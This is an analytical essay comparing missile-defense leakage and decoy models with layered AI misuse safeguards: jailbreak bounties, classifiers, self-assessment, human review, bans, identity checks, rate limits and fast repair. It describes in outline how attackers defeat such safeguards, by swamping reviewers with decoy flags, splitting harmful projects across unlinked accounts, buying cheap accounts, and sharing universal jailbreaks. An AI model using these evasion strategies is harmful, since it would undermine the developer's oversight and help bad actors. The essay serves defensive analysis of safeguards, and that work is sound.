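During development and testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that some jailbreaks exploited bugs in the surrounding software rather than errors in the classifiers' judgment. They warn that incorrect installation or configuration makes even a perfect classifier useless. A software bug of this kind is a common-mode failure, and a developer who tests the classifier without the rest of the product can miss it.

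### What zero successes can show

Testers in Anthropic's program spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, about ten months of full-time work for one person, and none of them found a full universal jailbreak.

That does rule out a system that breaks easily. If testers like these needed 100 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, the chance of finding none in 1,736 hours would be about 3 in 100 million. But it doesn't show that the success rate is zero. When N attempts produce no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/N, because a rate that high would still produce no successes 5% of the time. For the final system, the limit is one universal jailbreak per 66,000 queries, or one per 580 hours. At that rate, a team of ten working full time would need about a week and a half on average to find one.

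A test that finds no full universal jailbreaks can be weak evidence that none exist. Testers found four for the old pair of classifiers in 695,000 queries. At that rate, a test of 198,000 queries, the size of the final one, would find about one on average, and about a third of such tests would find none.

Even with a longer test, the limit would apply only to attackers like the ones who took part. No tester in the program found a full universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either, in nearly three times as many queries. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

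Money may explain part of the difference. Someone who earned the top reward after 1,736 hours would have made about $20 an hour. A skilled tester therefore had good reason to give up much sooner, but a government that wanted the answers might keep going.

The time a successful attack takes can also make a system look weaker than it is, because it leaves out failed attempts. The tester who found the final system's one serious vulnerability needed 30 hours, but all the testers together spent 1,736. The 95% interval for the average hours per vulnerability starts at about 310. The four universal jailbreaks for the old pair took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own estimates, and the only one for the exchange classifier took 100. These figures also leave out failed searches, so comparing them shows little about how much harder the attacker's job became.

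Fable 5 shows how a good test record can fail to predict what happens after release. Anthropic said that a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak. Soon after the launch, someone claimed to have broken the model, and Anthropic replied that the result wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

A jailbreak technique also led the US government to impose export controls on Anthropic's models. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The technique may not have been universal, so it doesn't contradict the bounty result. The 99% figure applies only to an attack Anthropic already knew about, and a new one could succeed much more often.

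### How long experts need

AISI measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to break them. Its testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the time required has risen in some cases. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort on the newer of two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025.

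If the expert makes attempts at a steady pace, this means, by the retry formula, that leakage per attempt fell 40-fold. Adding an independent layer that stops 97.5% of the attacks that used to get through would have the same effect. A persistent attacker who once needed a day of work to succeed could now need more than a month.

The figure of 40 may be very imprecise, though, because finding a jailbreak is partly a matter of luck. If search times vary as much as the retry formula implies, and each model's time comes from a single search, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600. Experts who work systematically probably have more consistent times, so the real uncertainty should be smaller. Distinguishing a 10-fold increase from a 100-fold one would still require several searches on each model.

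Biological misuse is also one of the areas developers defend most heavily. AISI found that safeguards vary hugely between developers and types of request, so a 40-fold improvement in this area doesn't mean a model has become much safer elsewhere. AISI measured whether the models complied, not whether their answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As automation takes over more of the search, hours of expert time will become a less useful measure of the effort an attack takes. Computing costs and the number of queries may matter more, since a developer can at least see the queries.

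### Checking conversations afterwards

Since June 2026, Anthropic has used another layer to look for attacks that its classifiers didn't stop. After each response, the system prompts Claude to assess the conversation and report whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to write only a short reply.

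On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its leakage is therefore 22% overall and 6% for high-priority conversations. These figures are based on treating the stronger classifier as correct, so they leave out any harmful conversation that both missed.

Self-assessment could easily share a weakness with the model's refusals, because the same model does both. An attacker who has convinced Claude that a request is harmless may also have misled its later assessment. But Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so its misses do not entirely overlap with theirs.

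The method wrongly flags about 1% of harmless conversations, 20 times the share of traffic that the final classifier system refuses. Anthropic can accept this more easily because the check comes after the answer, so a false alarm doesn't interrupt the customer. But a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false flags, which adds work for human reviewers. They can use the priority scores to decide which flagged conversations to read first.

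## Can safeguards be swamped or distracted?

An attacker can swamp a missile defense with more objects than it can shoot at, and some of those objects can be cheap decoys. AI filters are harder to swamp because they check every request without using up a limited stock of interceptors. But human reviewers can fall behind, and customers will accept only so many false refusals. Even without an attack, honest requests add to the reviewers' workload, and some are wrongly refused.

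### Decoys and free rides

Wilkening's model puts numbers on the choice between firing at decoys and letting warheads through without a shot. Pww is the chance that the defense classes a warhead as a warhead, and Pdw is the chance that it mistakes a decoy for one. If an attack contains W warheads and D decoys, the number of objects the defense has to shoot at is:

W* = Pww·W + Pdw·D

A warhead can leak through in two ways. The defense may class it as a decoy and give it a free ride, or may recognize it and then miss with every shot. If K* is the chance of destroying a warhead that the defense has recognized, the leakage is:

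q = 1 − Pww·K*

A looser threshold raises both Pww and Pdw. Whether that helps depends on how many interceptors the defender has. Suppose 10 warheads arrive with 100 decoys, and each interceptor has a kill probability of 0.8. The defense spreads its shots evenly and fires at most four at any object. The recognition rates below are invented for illustration.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
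|---|---|---|
| Warheads recognized (Pww) | 99% | 90% |
| Decoys mistaken for warheads (Pdw) | 30% | 5% |
| Objects to shoot at (W*) | 40 | 14 |
| Chance of stopping all 10 warheads with 100 interceptors | 71% | 34% |
| Chance of stopping all 10 warheads with 40 interceptors | 10% | 31% |

With 100 interceptors, the defender can take two or three shots at each of 40 objects, so the loose threshold is much better. With 40, the loose threshold leaves only one shot per object, and the defender does better to let some warheads pass without shooting at them. A defender running low on interceptors therefore has a reason to be less careful about what it lets pass.

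The worst case is a decoy that the sensors can't distinguish from a warhead. Wilkening considers an attack of 10 warheads with two such decoys each. The defense faces 30 objects instead of 10, so 100 interceptors protect only about as well as 33 would without decoys. Two decoys per warhead is realistic, since Britain apparently put that many on its submarine missiles in the 1980s to get past the defenses around Moscow.

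A study by the American Physical Society explains why decoys work so well against defenses meant to stop long-range missiles. Above the atmosphere, no air slows a light object, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The attacker can also disguise the warhead as a decoy. The defense may then have to shoot at everything, which could use up its interceptors. Air resistance strips away light decoys only in about the last 10 seconds before the warhead explodes. The next American interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, so it can hit more objects, but it will be no better at identifying which ones are warheads. Lamb and Grego (2025), who helped lead that study, wrote in *Golden Dome* that the problem of telling warheads from decoys "remains unsolved".

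Decoys also raise the cost of a defense. Moric (2025) modeled a two-layer American defense against a large Russian or Chinese attack in *Dome of Delusion*. If interceptors worked 90% of the time and the defense recognized every decoy, the United States would have to spend 8 times as much as the attacker. With two decoys per warhead and interceptors that worked half the time, it would have to spend 70 times as much. The decoys triple the number of targets, so they probably account for a factor of about three in this increase, and the weaker interceptors for another factor of about three.

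### Too many warheads at once

Real warheads can swamp a defense too. The defender may run out of interceptors over a long war, or more missiles may arrive at once than the radars can track and guide interceptors to. An attacker can also aim everything at one site, where interceptors based elsewhere can't help.

Wilkening calculates how many extra interceptors the last of these requires. Suppose North Korea has 100 missiles that can reach Japan and can launch 10 in a day. If Japan fires four interceptors at each missile, it needs 400 for the whole arsenal. But if it takes four sites to cover the country, North Korea could aim a day's 10 missiles at any one of them, so every site must always have 40 interceptors. The other three sites would each hold 40 that can't reach the attack, which raises the total to 520.

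### Leakage in combat

Iran's missile attacks on Israel since 2024 are the best recent test of a layered defense. Neither government published full data on the 2024 attacks, so *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* (Fetter and Wright, 2025) estimated leakage from videos, satellite images and press reports. Most figures for 2025 and 2026 come from JINSA, a Washington think tank that supports close US-Israeli defense ties and has access to Israeli officials.

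| Period | Missiles fired | Leakage | Measured as a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 110–130 in one night | 13–20% | Missiles that threatened Israel |
| October 2024 | 181 in one night | At least 14–20% | Missiles that threatened the Tel Aviv area |
| June 2025, whole war | 574 in 12 days | 15% | Missiles the defense tried to stop |
| June 2025, first half | Most of the 574 | 8% | Iran's missiles |
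| June 2025, second half | The rest | 16% | Iran's missiles |
| 2026, first two weeks | Over 430 on the first day, at all countries | 3% | Missiles fired at Israel |
| March 13–22, 2026 | Far fewer per day | About 27% | Missiles fired at Israel |

The rows aren't fully comparable. *Shielded by Fire* (Cicurel, 2025) reports that 532 missiles threatened Israel in June 2025. The defense tried to stop 322 of them and stopped 273. The other 49 hit populated areas, bases or infrastructure. Leakage was 15% of the missiles the defense engaged but 9% of those that threatened Israel, because many fell in open areas or failed in flight. Israel's Defense Ministry gave a similar interception rate of 86%, according to FDD (2025), another Washington think tank. The figures for 2026 count only hits on populated areas.

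The estimates for 2024 also vary. The American Physical Society put the April interception rate at 60% to 80%, partly because about ten more missiles may have landed too far from their targets to be counted. For October, Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* repeated Fetter and Wright's analysis and got nearly the same result.

#### Did larger salvos leak more?

Iran designed the October 2024 attack to oversaturate Israel's defenses, according to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025). Iran fired only ballistic missiles, which arrive much faster than drones, and coordinated its launches so that Israel couldn't reload. But leakage near Tel Aviv was about the same as in the smaller April attack.

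The size of the salvo seems to have mattered more for the missiles that Israel didn't try to stop. At least 32 missiles hit Nevatim Airbase, and Fetter and Wright think the defenders engaged few of those aimed there because they were saving interceptors for populated areas. The damage was too small to close the base. An attacker can thus get more missiles through a defense even if the interceptors remain just as accurate.

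In June 2025, leakage rose as Iran's salvos got smaller. Faucon and Smith (2025), in *Through Trial and Error, Iran Found Gaps in Israel’s Storied Air Defenses*, report that it doubled from the first half of the war to the second. On June 22, the worst day, 10 of 27 missiles hit Israel. Since Iran was firing fewer missiles by then, that one day may account for much of the increase. Leakage could also change quickly. EurAsian Times' *From 90% To 65%* relays an NBC News report that the interception rate fell from 90% to 65% within about a day.

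Small salvos probably leak more for reasons other than their size. Cicurel writes that around June 18 Iran turned to heavier and more accurate missiles, spread its attacks over more of the day, and aimed more of them at cities.

The same pattern returned in 2026 on a larger scale. JINSA's *The Eroding Shield* (2026) reports that the hit rate on Israel rose from 3% to about 27%, even though Iran's launches fell from more than 430 on the first day to fewer than 30 a day in the second week. JINSA attributes the rise mainly to cluster warheads, which split into 24 to 80 small bombs. It also reports that Iran had damaged major radars and their links to the interceptor batteries. Such damage can weaken every layer that relies on the same radar.

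#### Did falling stocks raise leakage?

Interceptor shortages may have increased leakage, but these figures can't show by how much. The United States used more than 150 THAAD interceptors in June 2025, about a quarter of its supply, and Cicurel estimates that replacing them could take a year and a half. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, published after fighting had resumed in 2026, puts the remaining supply at about 250. JINSA cites reports that Israel let some missiles through in 2026 to save interceptors, which would raise leakage directly.

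But Iran was changing its missiles and tactics while stocks were falling. An analyst quoted in The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* thought new launch tactics and cluster warheads were the most likely reasons for the late rise in hits, and expected shortages to matter more in a longer war.

Iran got better results from fewer missiles after it had seen what worked. For AI developers, this is the more worrying part of the record, because a modest number of better requests may not be as easy to notice as a flood.

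### What can run out in an AI stack

Automated filters do need more computing when traffic grows, but a developer can rent that much faster than a country can replace interceptors.

The second stage of a cascade is easier to overload. At the 5.5% rate in Anthropic's trial, the larger classifier checks 5.5 million of every 100 million exchanges. If the traffic changed so that the probe passed on 11%, the larger classifier would have twice as much work. A developer without spare capacity could make customers wait, let some exchanges go unchecked, or raise the probe's threshold. Waiting keeps the protection but annoys customers, and the other two options let some attacks skip the larger classifier.

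Customers will also tolerate only so many false refusals. At a flag rate of 0.05%, 100 million exchanges produce 50,000 flags, almost all of them on harmless requests. At the 0.38% rate of Anthropic's earlier system, they would produce 380,000. After a disease outbreak or the discovery of a serious software flaw, many honest people would ask questions that look suspicious, and false refusals would rise just when those people most needed answers. This would put pressure on the developer to loosen the filter for everyone, including attackers.

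Human reviewers are the scarcest resource. The filter can block a flagged request without human help, but someone still has to work out whether the customer is an attacker and whether to close the account. At five minutes each, reading all 50,000 flags would take one reviewer more than 500 working days.

Specialized reviewers have the same problem as Wilkening's four missile sites. A biology expert may not be able to judge malicious code, so a company needs spare capacity in each team even if the total number of flags stays the same.

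### One real attack in 5,000 flags

Suppose 10 of the 100 million exchanges are real attacks and the filter catches every one. Then 49,990 of the 50,000 flags are false, and only one flag in 5,000 is real.

The filter is still useful. Before filtering, one exchange in 10 million was an attack, so the filter has made the reviewers' search 2,000 times easier. The search is still hard because attacks are extremely rare to begin with. Wilkening's worst case had two decoys for each warhead, while here there are 10 million harmless exchanges for each attack. The defense is manageable only because Pdw, the chance of mistaking a harmless exchange for an attack, is tiny.

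For half of the flagged exchanges to be real attacks, the filter could wrongly flag only 10 exchanges in 100 million, 5,000 times fewer than it does now. Raising the filter's threshold enough to achieve this would almost certainly let real attacks through.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed number of attacks. With 1,000 attacks instead of 10, one flag in 50 would be real. A single persistent attacker could make 1,000 attempts in a day or so, which gives reviewers a way to make their work easier.

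### Honest experts as natural decoys

Reviewers can look at each customer's total flags instead of single flags. Suppose the 100 million exchanges come from a million customers with 100 exchanges each, and false flags fall on them at random. About 49,000 customers would have at least one false flag, but only about 20 would have three or more, so an attacker with a dozen flagged attempts would be easy to find.

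In practice, false flags cluster among certain customers. A virologist or a security engineer asks suspicious-looking questions every week because the job requires it. Suppose that people in jobs like these make up 1% of customers and receive half of the false flags. Those 10,000 customers would average 2.5 flags each, and about 4,600 of them would have three or more. Counting flags by customer is still useful, since 4,600 customers are far fewer than 49,000, but reviewers would have more than 200 times as many innocent people to rule out as they would if flags fell at random.

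False flags cluster on these customers, much as separately written programs often fail on the same hard inputs. A second classifier may not help much if it flags the same customers.

These experts are also among the customers a developer least wants to drive away, because they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers use them. Treating them as suspects wastes their time as well as the reviewer's, whereas a missile defender who shoots down a decoy harms no one on its own side.

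### Deliberate distraction

Attackers could deliberately add to the reviewers' work by sending harmless requests that look dangerous. Suppose reviewers can read 5,000 of 50,000 flags, chosen at random, and 10 of the flags are real attacks. Each attack has a 10% chance of being read, and reviewers have a 65% chance of finding at least one. If attackers add another 50,000 false flags, the chance of finding at least one falls to 40%.

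Reviewers wouldn't choose flags at random. If they used priority scores like those from Anthropic's self-assessment, and all the real attacks ranked in the top tenth, 5,000 reviews would be enough to find them. The distraction would then work only if the false flags ranked as high as the real ones. They would have to look like serious attacks, which would give the company reason to close the accounts behind them.

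Distraction also helps an attacker less here than in missile defense. A decoy can draw away the interceptor that would have hit the warhead, but a long review queue doesn't stop the filter from blocking what it recognizes. The attacker does gain time, because unreviewed accounts stay open. This delay matters most for checks that happen after the model has answered, because the attacker may already have the harmful answer by then.

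It is hard to say how well this would work against a real company, because the attack tests by Anthropic, Gray Swan and FAR.AI measure what gets past automated safeguards, not how reviewers perform as their queue grows. A developer could find out fairly cheaply by adding known test cases to the queue and counting how many of them the reviewers find on quiet and busy days.

### Harm in small pieces

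A cluster warhead gets around a defense by releasing many small bombs, each hard to track and hit, and together too many to shoot at. Wilkening expected chemical and biological weapons to come in this form, with tens or hundreds of small bombs on each missile, and concluded that a defense would have to destroy such missiles while their engines were still burning. Israel has had to rely more on Arrow-3, its highest-reaching interceptor, to hit cluster missiles early.

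An attacker might also split a dangerous project into many questions that are each harmless in isolation. Suppose that a filter stops 99% of requests for the whole project but flags each of 20 separate questions only 2.5% of the time, the same rate as for the experts' questions in the example above. If the flags are independent, all 20 questions get through 60% of the time. A stricter filter would also flag more honest experts, because they ask the same questions.

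A better approach is to judge the questions together. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can connect questions within it, and a review of the account can connect conversations weeks apart. Neither can connect questions sent from unrelated accounts or to different companies. In missile defense, the pieces start out in one place, where an interceptor can destroy them all, but the pieces of a harmful project may never be together anywhere the developer can see.

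An attacker who splits a project into 20 questions must combine the answers correctly before they are of any use, whereas a missile's bomblets each explode without help. Someone who knows which questions to ask, and can tell when an answer is wrong, already has much of the expertise that the safeguards are meant to withhold. Splitting up a project therefore probably helps a skilled attacker more than a novice.

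## Can the defender stop an attacker from trying again?

A developer can't stop a determined attacker from trying again, but it can make each new try take time and money. It can close accounts, check identities, limit the riskiest abilities to approved users, restrict how fast people send requests, and fix weaknesses before many attackers have used them. Each measure also burdens honest users.

### Closing accounts

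The retry formula treats a failed attempt as free. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with chance q, and that after each failure the developer closes the account with chance b. Let s be the chance that an account produces a success before it closes. If an attempt fails and the account stays open, the attacker is back at the start, so:

s = q + (1 − q)(1 − b)s

Solving for s gives:

s = q / (q + b − qb)

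With q = 0.001% and b = 1%, s is about 0.1%, and an attacker needs about 1,000 accounts for a 63% chance of success. Each account lasts about 100 attempts on average, so the attacker gets about 100,000 attempts in total, the same number the retry formula gives without any bans. Bans add the price of a new account to about every hundred attempts, but they don't make any single attempt less likely to work. Destroying a launcher has a similar effect, since the enemy has to find another one before firing again.

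That price may be low. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found online job offers of $12 to $15 for each new Gmail account and $150 for each verified account on a financial platform. At those prices, 1,000 accounts would cost $12,000 to $15,000 without verification and $150,000 with it. Accounts with an AI company could cost more or less than either.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice attacker as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. With that budget, an attacker could buy 2,000 accounts at $15 each and have an 86% chance of success, but only 200 accounts at $150 each, with an 18% chance. A government could easily afford either price.

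One weak assumption in the formula is that every attempt carries the same risk of a ban. The attempts that get past the filters may also be the ones the account monitor misses. Suppose that 90% of attempts are clumsy, never succeed, and lead to a ban 1.1% of the time. The other 10% are skillful, with a 0.01% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of a ban. The average chances of success and of a ban are still q = 0.001% and b = 1%, but an attacker who makes only skillful attempts has a 9% chance of success per account. That attacker needs about 11 accounts, instead of 1,000, for a 63% chance of success.

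A developer could ban people after fewer suspicious requests, but it would also ban more honest customers. In the earlier example of false flags, closing every account with three flags would shut out about 4,600 innocent experts. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. About 398,000 users appealed, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans.

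That is 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. The true share of mistakes is probably higher than 0.4%, because some people Anthropic banned by mistake won't have appealed. The total number of bans includes those for other reasons, such as using Claude from an unsupported country, so it doesn't show how many people were seeking dangerous help.

### Knowing who is behind an account

Bans work better when a new account is hard to get. Anthropic has begun to ask some users for proof of identity. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, they must show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. The check excludes people without a suitable document and requires the rest to trust Persona with sensitive data.

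Besides raising the price of an account, an identity check means that an attacker who uses their own name risks being found by the police, and one who uses other people's names has to find a new person after every ban. Checks can also help a developer link accounts to each other. If closing one account exposed nine unused ones from the same batch, the attacker in the first example would need about 10,000 accounts instead of 1,000.

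Several proposed defenses depend on such links. *Magnet* (2026) adds up, across separate conversations, what each user has learned to do, which could catch someone who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking questions. But it assumes the attacker stays on one account.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attackers who split a harmful task across identities that the defender can't link. They built 91 tasks that a model would refuse as a whole but would complete in pieces, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They allowed each defense to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten defenses they tested stopped the attacks within those limits.

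In theory, a defense can work by treating new accounts with more suspicion, if honest users have long-standing accounts and the attacker has to use new ones. This is hard on new customers. Sun and colleagues also proved that the advantage disappears once the attacker can retry and learn from refusals. In one test, an attacker with a fixed approach succeeded 47% of the time, while one that learned from what the defense allowed succeeded 99%. Sun and colleagues list reliable links between identities and a cost for each new identity among the possible remedies.

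The tasks split neatly into harmless pieces, so the results are less relevant to requests that are plainly harmful on their own. Real attackers also don't always hide their accounts well enough. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) cites an espionage campaign whose operators split their intrusions into plausible requests. Anthropic disrupted the campaign partly by finding and banning their accounts.

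A developer that knows little about its users may have to shut all of them out. The US export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

### Reserving the riskiest abilities

A developer can give ordinary users a restricted model and loosen the restrictions only for people it has approved, rather than checking everyone. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Anthropic, for example, expects Fable 5 to block computer security activities such as penetration testing, in which professionals break into a system with its owner's permission, until the company can better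 limit access to trustworthy users.

OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Red unlocks more and requires separate approval. According to OpenAI, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. The key is a small device that proves the account holder is the one signing in. Its login secret can't be copied, so an approved account is harder to steal or share. An approved account is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one because it faces fewer refusals, so OpenAI keeps some safeguards in place even for approved users.

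This protection makes it harder for honest applicants to get and keep access. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and support staff can't overturn a failed identity check. OpenAI also removed access from some Blue users after fixing an error in its verification process, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of approval. People who don't meet the security requirements can still use ChatGPT, but Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they go back to standard access.

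Anthropic runs a similar program and aims to decide on applications within seven business days. It offers individuals only one tier, called Defense Access. Organizations in that tier must require a second proof of identity at login and replace software access keys at least every seven days, and stricter rules apply from December 15, 2026. The engineer behind ./techtipsy objects to waiting days, handing over a passport and giving up exemptions from data storage for permission to protect a product the engineer already controls.

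A lone novice would find it hard to pass as a security company, but a government or a criminal group could use a real company or pay someone who already has access. Restricted access therefore probably stops far more novices than well-funded groups, although AI companies don't publish how many harmful applicants they turn away.

### Slowing attempts down

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. It makes the attacker's search take longer but doesn't change q or the number of attempts needed. If q is 0.001%, an attacker needs 100,000 attempts on average. With a limit of 50 a day per account, this takes more than five years on one account but 20 days on 100 accounts used in parallel. Like bans, rate limits lose most of their effect when accounts are cheap.

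A low limit on all requests would inconvenience programmers and companies that send thousands a day. A developer can instead limit only the requests that its filter flags. Most customers would never notice this limit, but it would restrict experts whose work looks suspicious, and it wouldn't slow an attacker whose attempts don't trigger the filter. A rate limit is useful mainly because it gives reviewers time to close the account or fix the vulnerability before the attacker gets far.

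### Closing the hole

Suppose that a new hole appears on average 30 days after the last repair and takes 3 days to close. Each cycle lasts 33 days and the system is open for 3 of them, or 9% of the time. In general, if F is the average time until a new hole appears and R is the time it stays open:

share of time open = R / (F + R)

R starts when an attacker can first use the hole, not when the developer learns of it, so faster repair helps much less if the developer takes ten days to notice the hole.

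| Time to notice | Time to repair | Share of time open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 days | 9% |
| None | 16 hours | 2% |
| 10 days | 3 days | 30% |
| 10 days | 16 hours | 26% |

A jailbreak that one attacker keeps secret could keep working for months, which is a reason to pay people who report jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues goes further and buys jailbreaks on black markets when they become cheap enough for a novice to afford.

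#### Why a shared jailbreak changes the problem

Against an attacker who has to find a jailbreak alone, the main protection is the number of attempts it takes. But once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can use it without searching. If it took 100,000 attempts to find and 1,000 people use it, that averages 100 attempts per user. Making it ten times harder to find would delay the first user, but the people who copy it still wouldn't have to search. After publication, the harm depends on how many people use the jailbreak and how much they can do before the developer blocks it.

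Bans also give less protection once an attacker has a working jailbreak. Anthropic's self-assessment, described earlier, flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations. Even if every flag closed an account immediately, an attacker who needed 20 answers from 20 conversations would lose only about 16 accounts.

Fast repair can interrupt such a project. If a novice can use only three answers a day, 20 answers take about a week, and a three-day repair stops the project after about nine. But an expert might collect all 20 in an afternoon. A system that is closed 91% of the time will stop most people who try it on a random day, but a patient attacker could keep checking until the next hole appears, which in the example is about a month later.

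#### How fast repair can be

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was the first careful test of fast repair. The researchers gave a defense one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per kind, and the researchers retrained a request filter on them. Averaged over three models from that period, the attacks' success rate fell more than 240-fold for the same kinds of attack and more than 15-fold for variants that the filter hadn't seen. Much of the improvement came from the generated attacks. Across both sets, the filter let through 12% of attacks when trained without them and about 1.3% when trained with them.

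Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so nobody was searching for ways around the repaired filter. They also assumed that the developer could recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards. They caution that fast repair may not be enough when a single answer can cause great harm, because the attacker still has the answer after the filter is repaired.

A commercial product has since used the same idea. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system at the Chinese security company Sangfor that writes new training examples, checks them and retrains a filter. The system takes 16 to 24 hours to deal with a new threat, including about two hours of staff time. The old method took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a less common language, because the models that write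 its training examples are weak in such languages.

The number of threats matters as much as the speed. Fifteen threats in two months is seven or eight a month, and Sangfor's staff had been able to handle only three or four a month. Under the old method, the list of open holes would have grown every month, no matter how carefully the staff made each repair.

Repairing a filter can also help honest users. Before an update to handle a role-play jailbreak, Sangfor's filter caught 97% of the attacks but also blocked 67% of the harmless requests written in the same style. After the update, it caught 98% of the attacks and blocked 2% of the harmless requests.

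The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time it takes to discover a threat, which is still long for some kinds of threats. Sangfor's detector for new kinds of harmful content alerts staff only after finding at least 30 similar conversations. This is reasonable for gambling advice, one of the new threats, but 30 conversations about a biological weapon would be far too many. The system also can't yet handle attacks that develop over several messages.

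Two other automatic approaches also have trouble discovering new attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates itself on inputs that look unlike its training data, and it still performed well on familiar requests after the updates. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on two new kinds of misinformation, none of the inputs looked unusual, so it never updated. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published attacks at set intervals, such as every week or month. With a weekly search, the repair would start three or four days after an attack was published, on average, and the search can't find unpublished attacks.

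#### Does the developer ever run out of holes?

Repeated repair should make new holes harder to find. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models this with N possible attacks, of which k still work. A tester who picks attacks at random needs N/k tries on average to find the next one that works. With 1,000 possible attacks, the average is 10 tries when 100 still work and 1,000 when only one does. Finding and blocking all 1,000 one at a time would take about 7,500 tries. If the attacks fell into 100 families of ten, and each repair blocked a whole family, blocking them all would take about 520 tries.

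Attackers also take longer to find each new hole if they search in the same way, so good repairs increase F, the time until the next hole. In practice the list of possible attacks changes, because a new model or a retrained filter can bring new weaknesses. Some holes are also slow to fix. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows a higher rating for jailbreaks that exploit a basic ability of the model, since these could take a long time to repair.

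There is some evidence of progress from one model to the next. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that in tests, the bug-bounty company 0DIN found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. Those 11 were known before Fable 5 came out, and they worked on its first day. The suspension in June cut the test short, so the real number is probably higher. Most old jailbreaks had stopped working, but an attacker with a collection of them could still have started with one that worked.

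### Turning delay into an estimate of risk

Bans and repairs mostly delay an attacker, and Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could use the length of that delay to estimate harm. They wrote an example safety case (a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit) for a hypothetical developer.

The developer pays skilled testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long each answer takes. When it would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds time to their score, because an actual ban would interrupt the search. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity check. If that took half an hour, the 1,000 accounts in the first example would add 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

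Experts supply most of the other inputs. They estimate how many people try to cause the harm each year, how long those people are willing to spend, how much damage a success would do, and how the chance of success grows with time, both without AI and with an unprotected model. If an attacker makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) extra days to get r requests past the safeguards, the model assumes that:

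chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance after r/Q days without them

Suppose a project needs 60 answers, and an attacker can get three a day from an unprotected model, so getting them all takes 20 days. If the safeguards add one day per answer, it takes 80 days. If half of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth would persist for 80, the safeguards cut the number who get all 60 answers by a factor of five. The full calculation gives the expected harm per year that the AI model adds, compared with a world without it.

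The calculation can also show how quickly a developer needs to respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices need a long time to complete a project. The developer had promised to fix such problems within one month, restricting access to the model if necessary, which would be soon enough to keep risk below the limit.

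The three-month figure depends on invented inputs, and several assumptions behind it are weak. One is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try to cause harm, although a famous jailbreak could well attract more of them. Another is that AI affects the risk only by saving attackers time. This ignores money, which could limit an attacker more than time does if they have to buy 1,000 verified accounts. Estimating the effect of bans also takes some guesswork, because testers can't legally use every method available to a criminal.

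The safety case covers only novices working alone on projects that take at least two weeks, so it doesn't fit a well-funded group or a harm that needs only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats for future work and describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. The model is useful because a developer must write down how many attackers it expects and how long it can take to respond, so that others can challenge the numbers.

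### When anyone can download the model

None of these measures works once people can download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who runs a copy on their own computer has no account to lose, shows no ID and faces no rate limit. They can also remove the model's trained refusals. The developer can release a repaired version, but the old copies will still work. The same is true if someone steals the weights of a private model.

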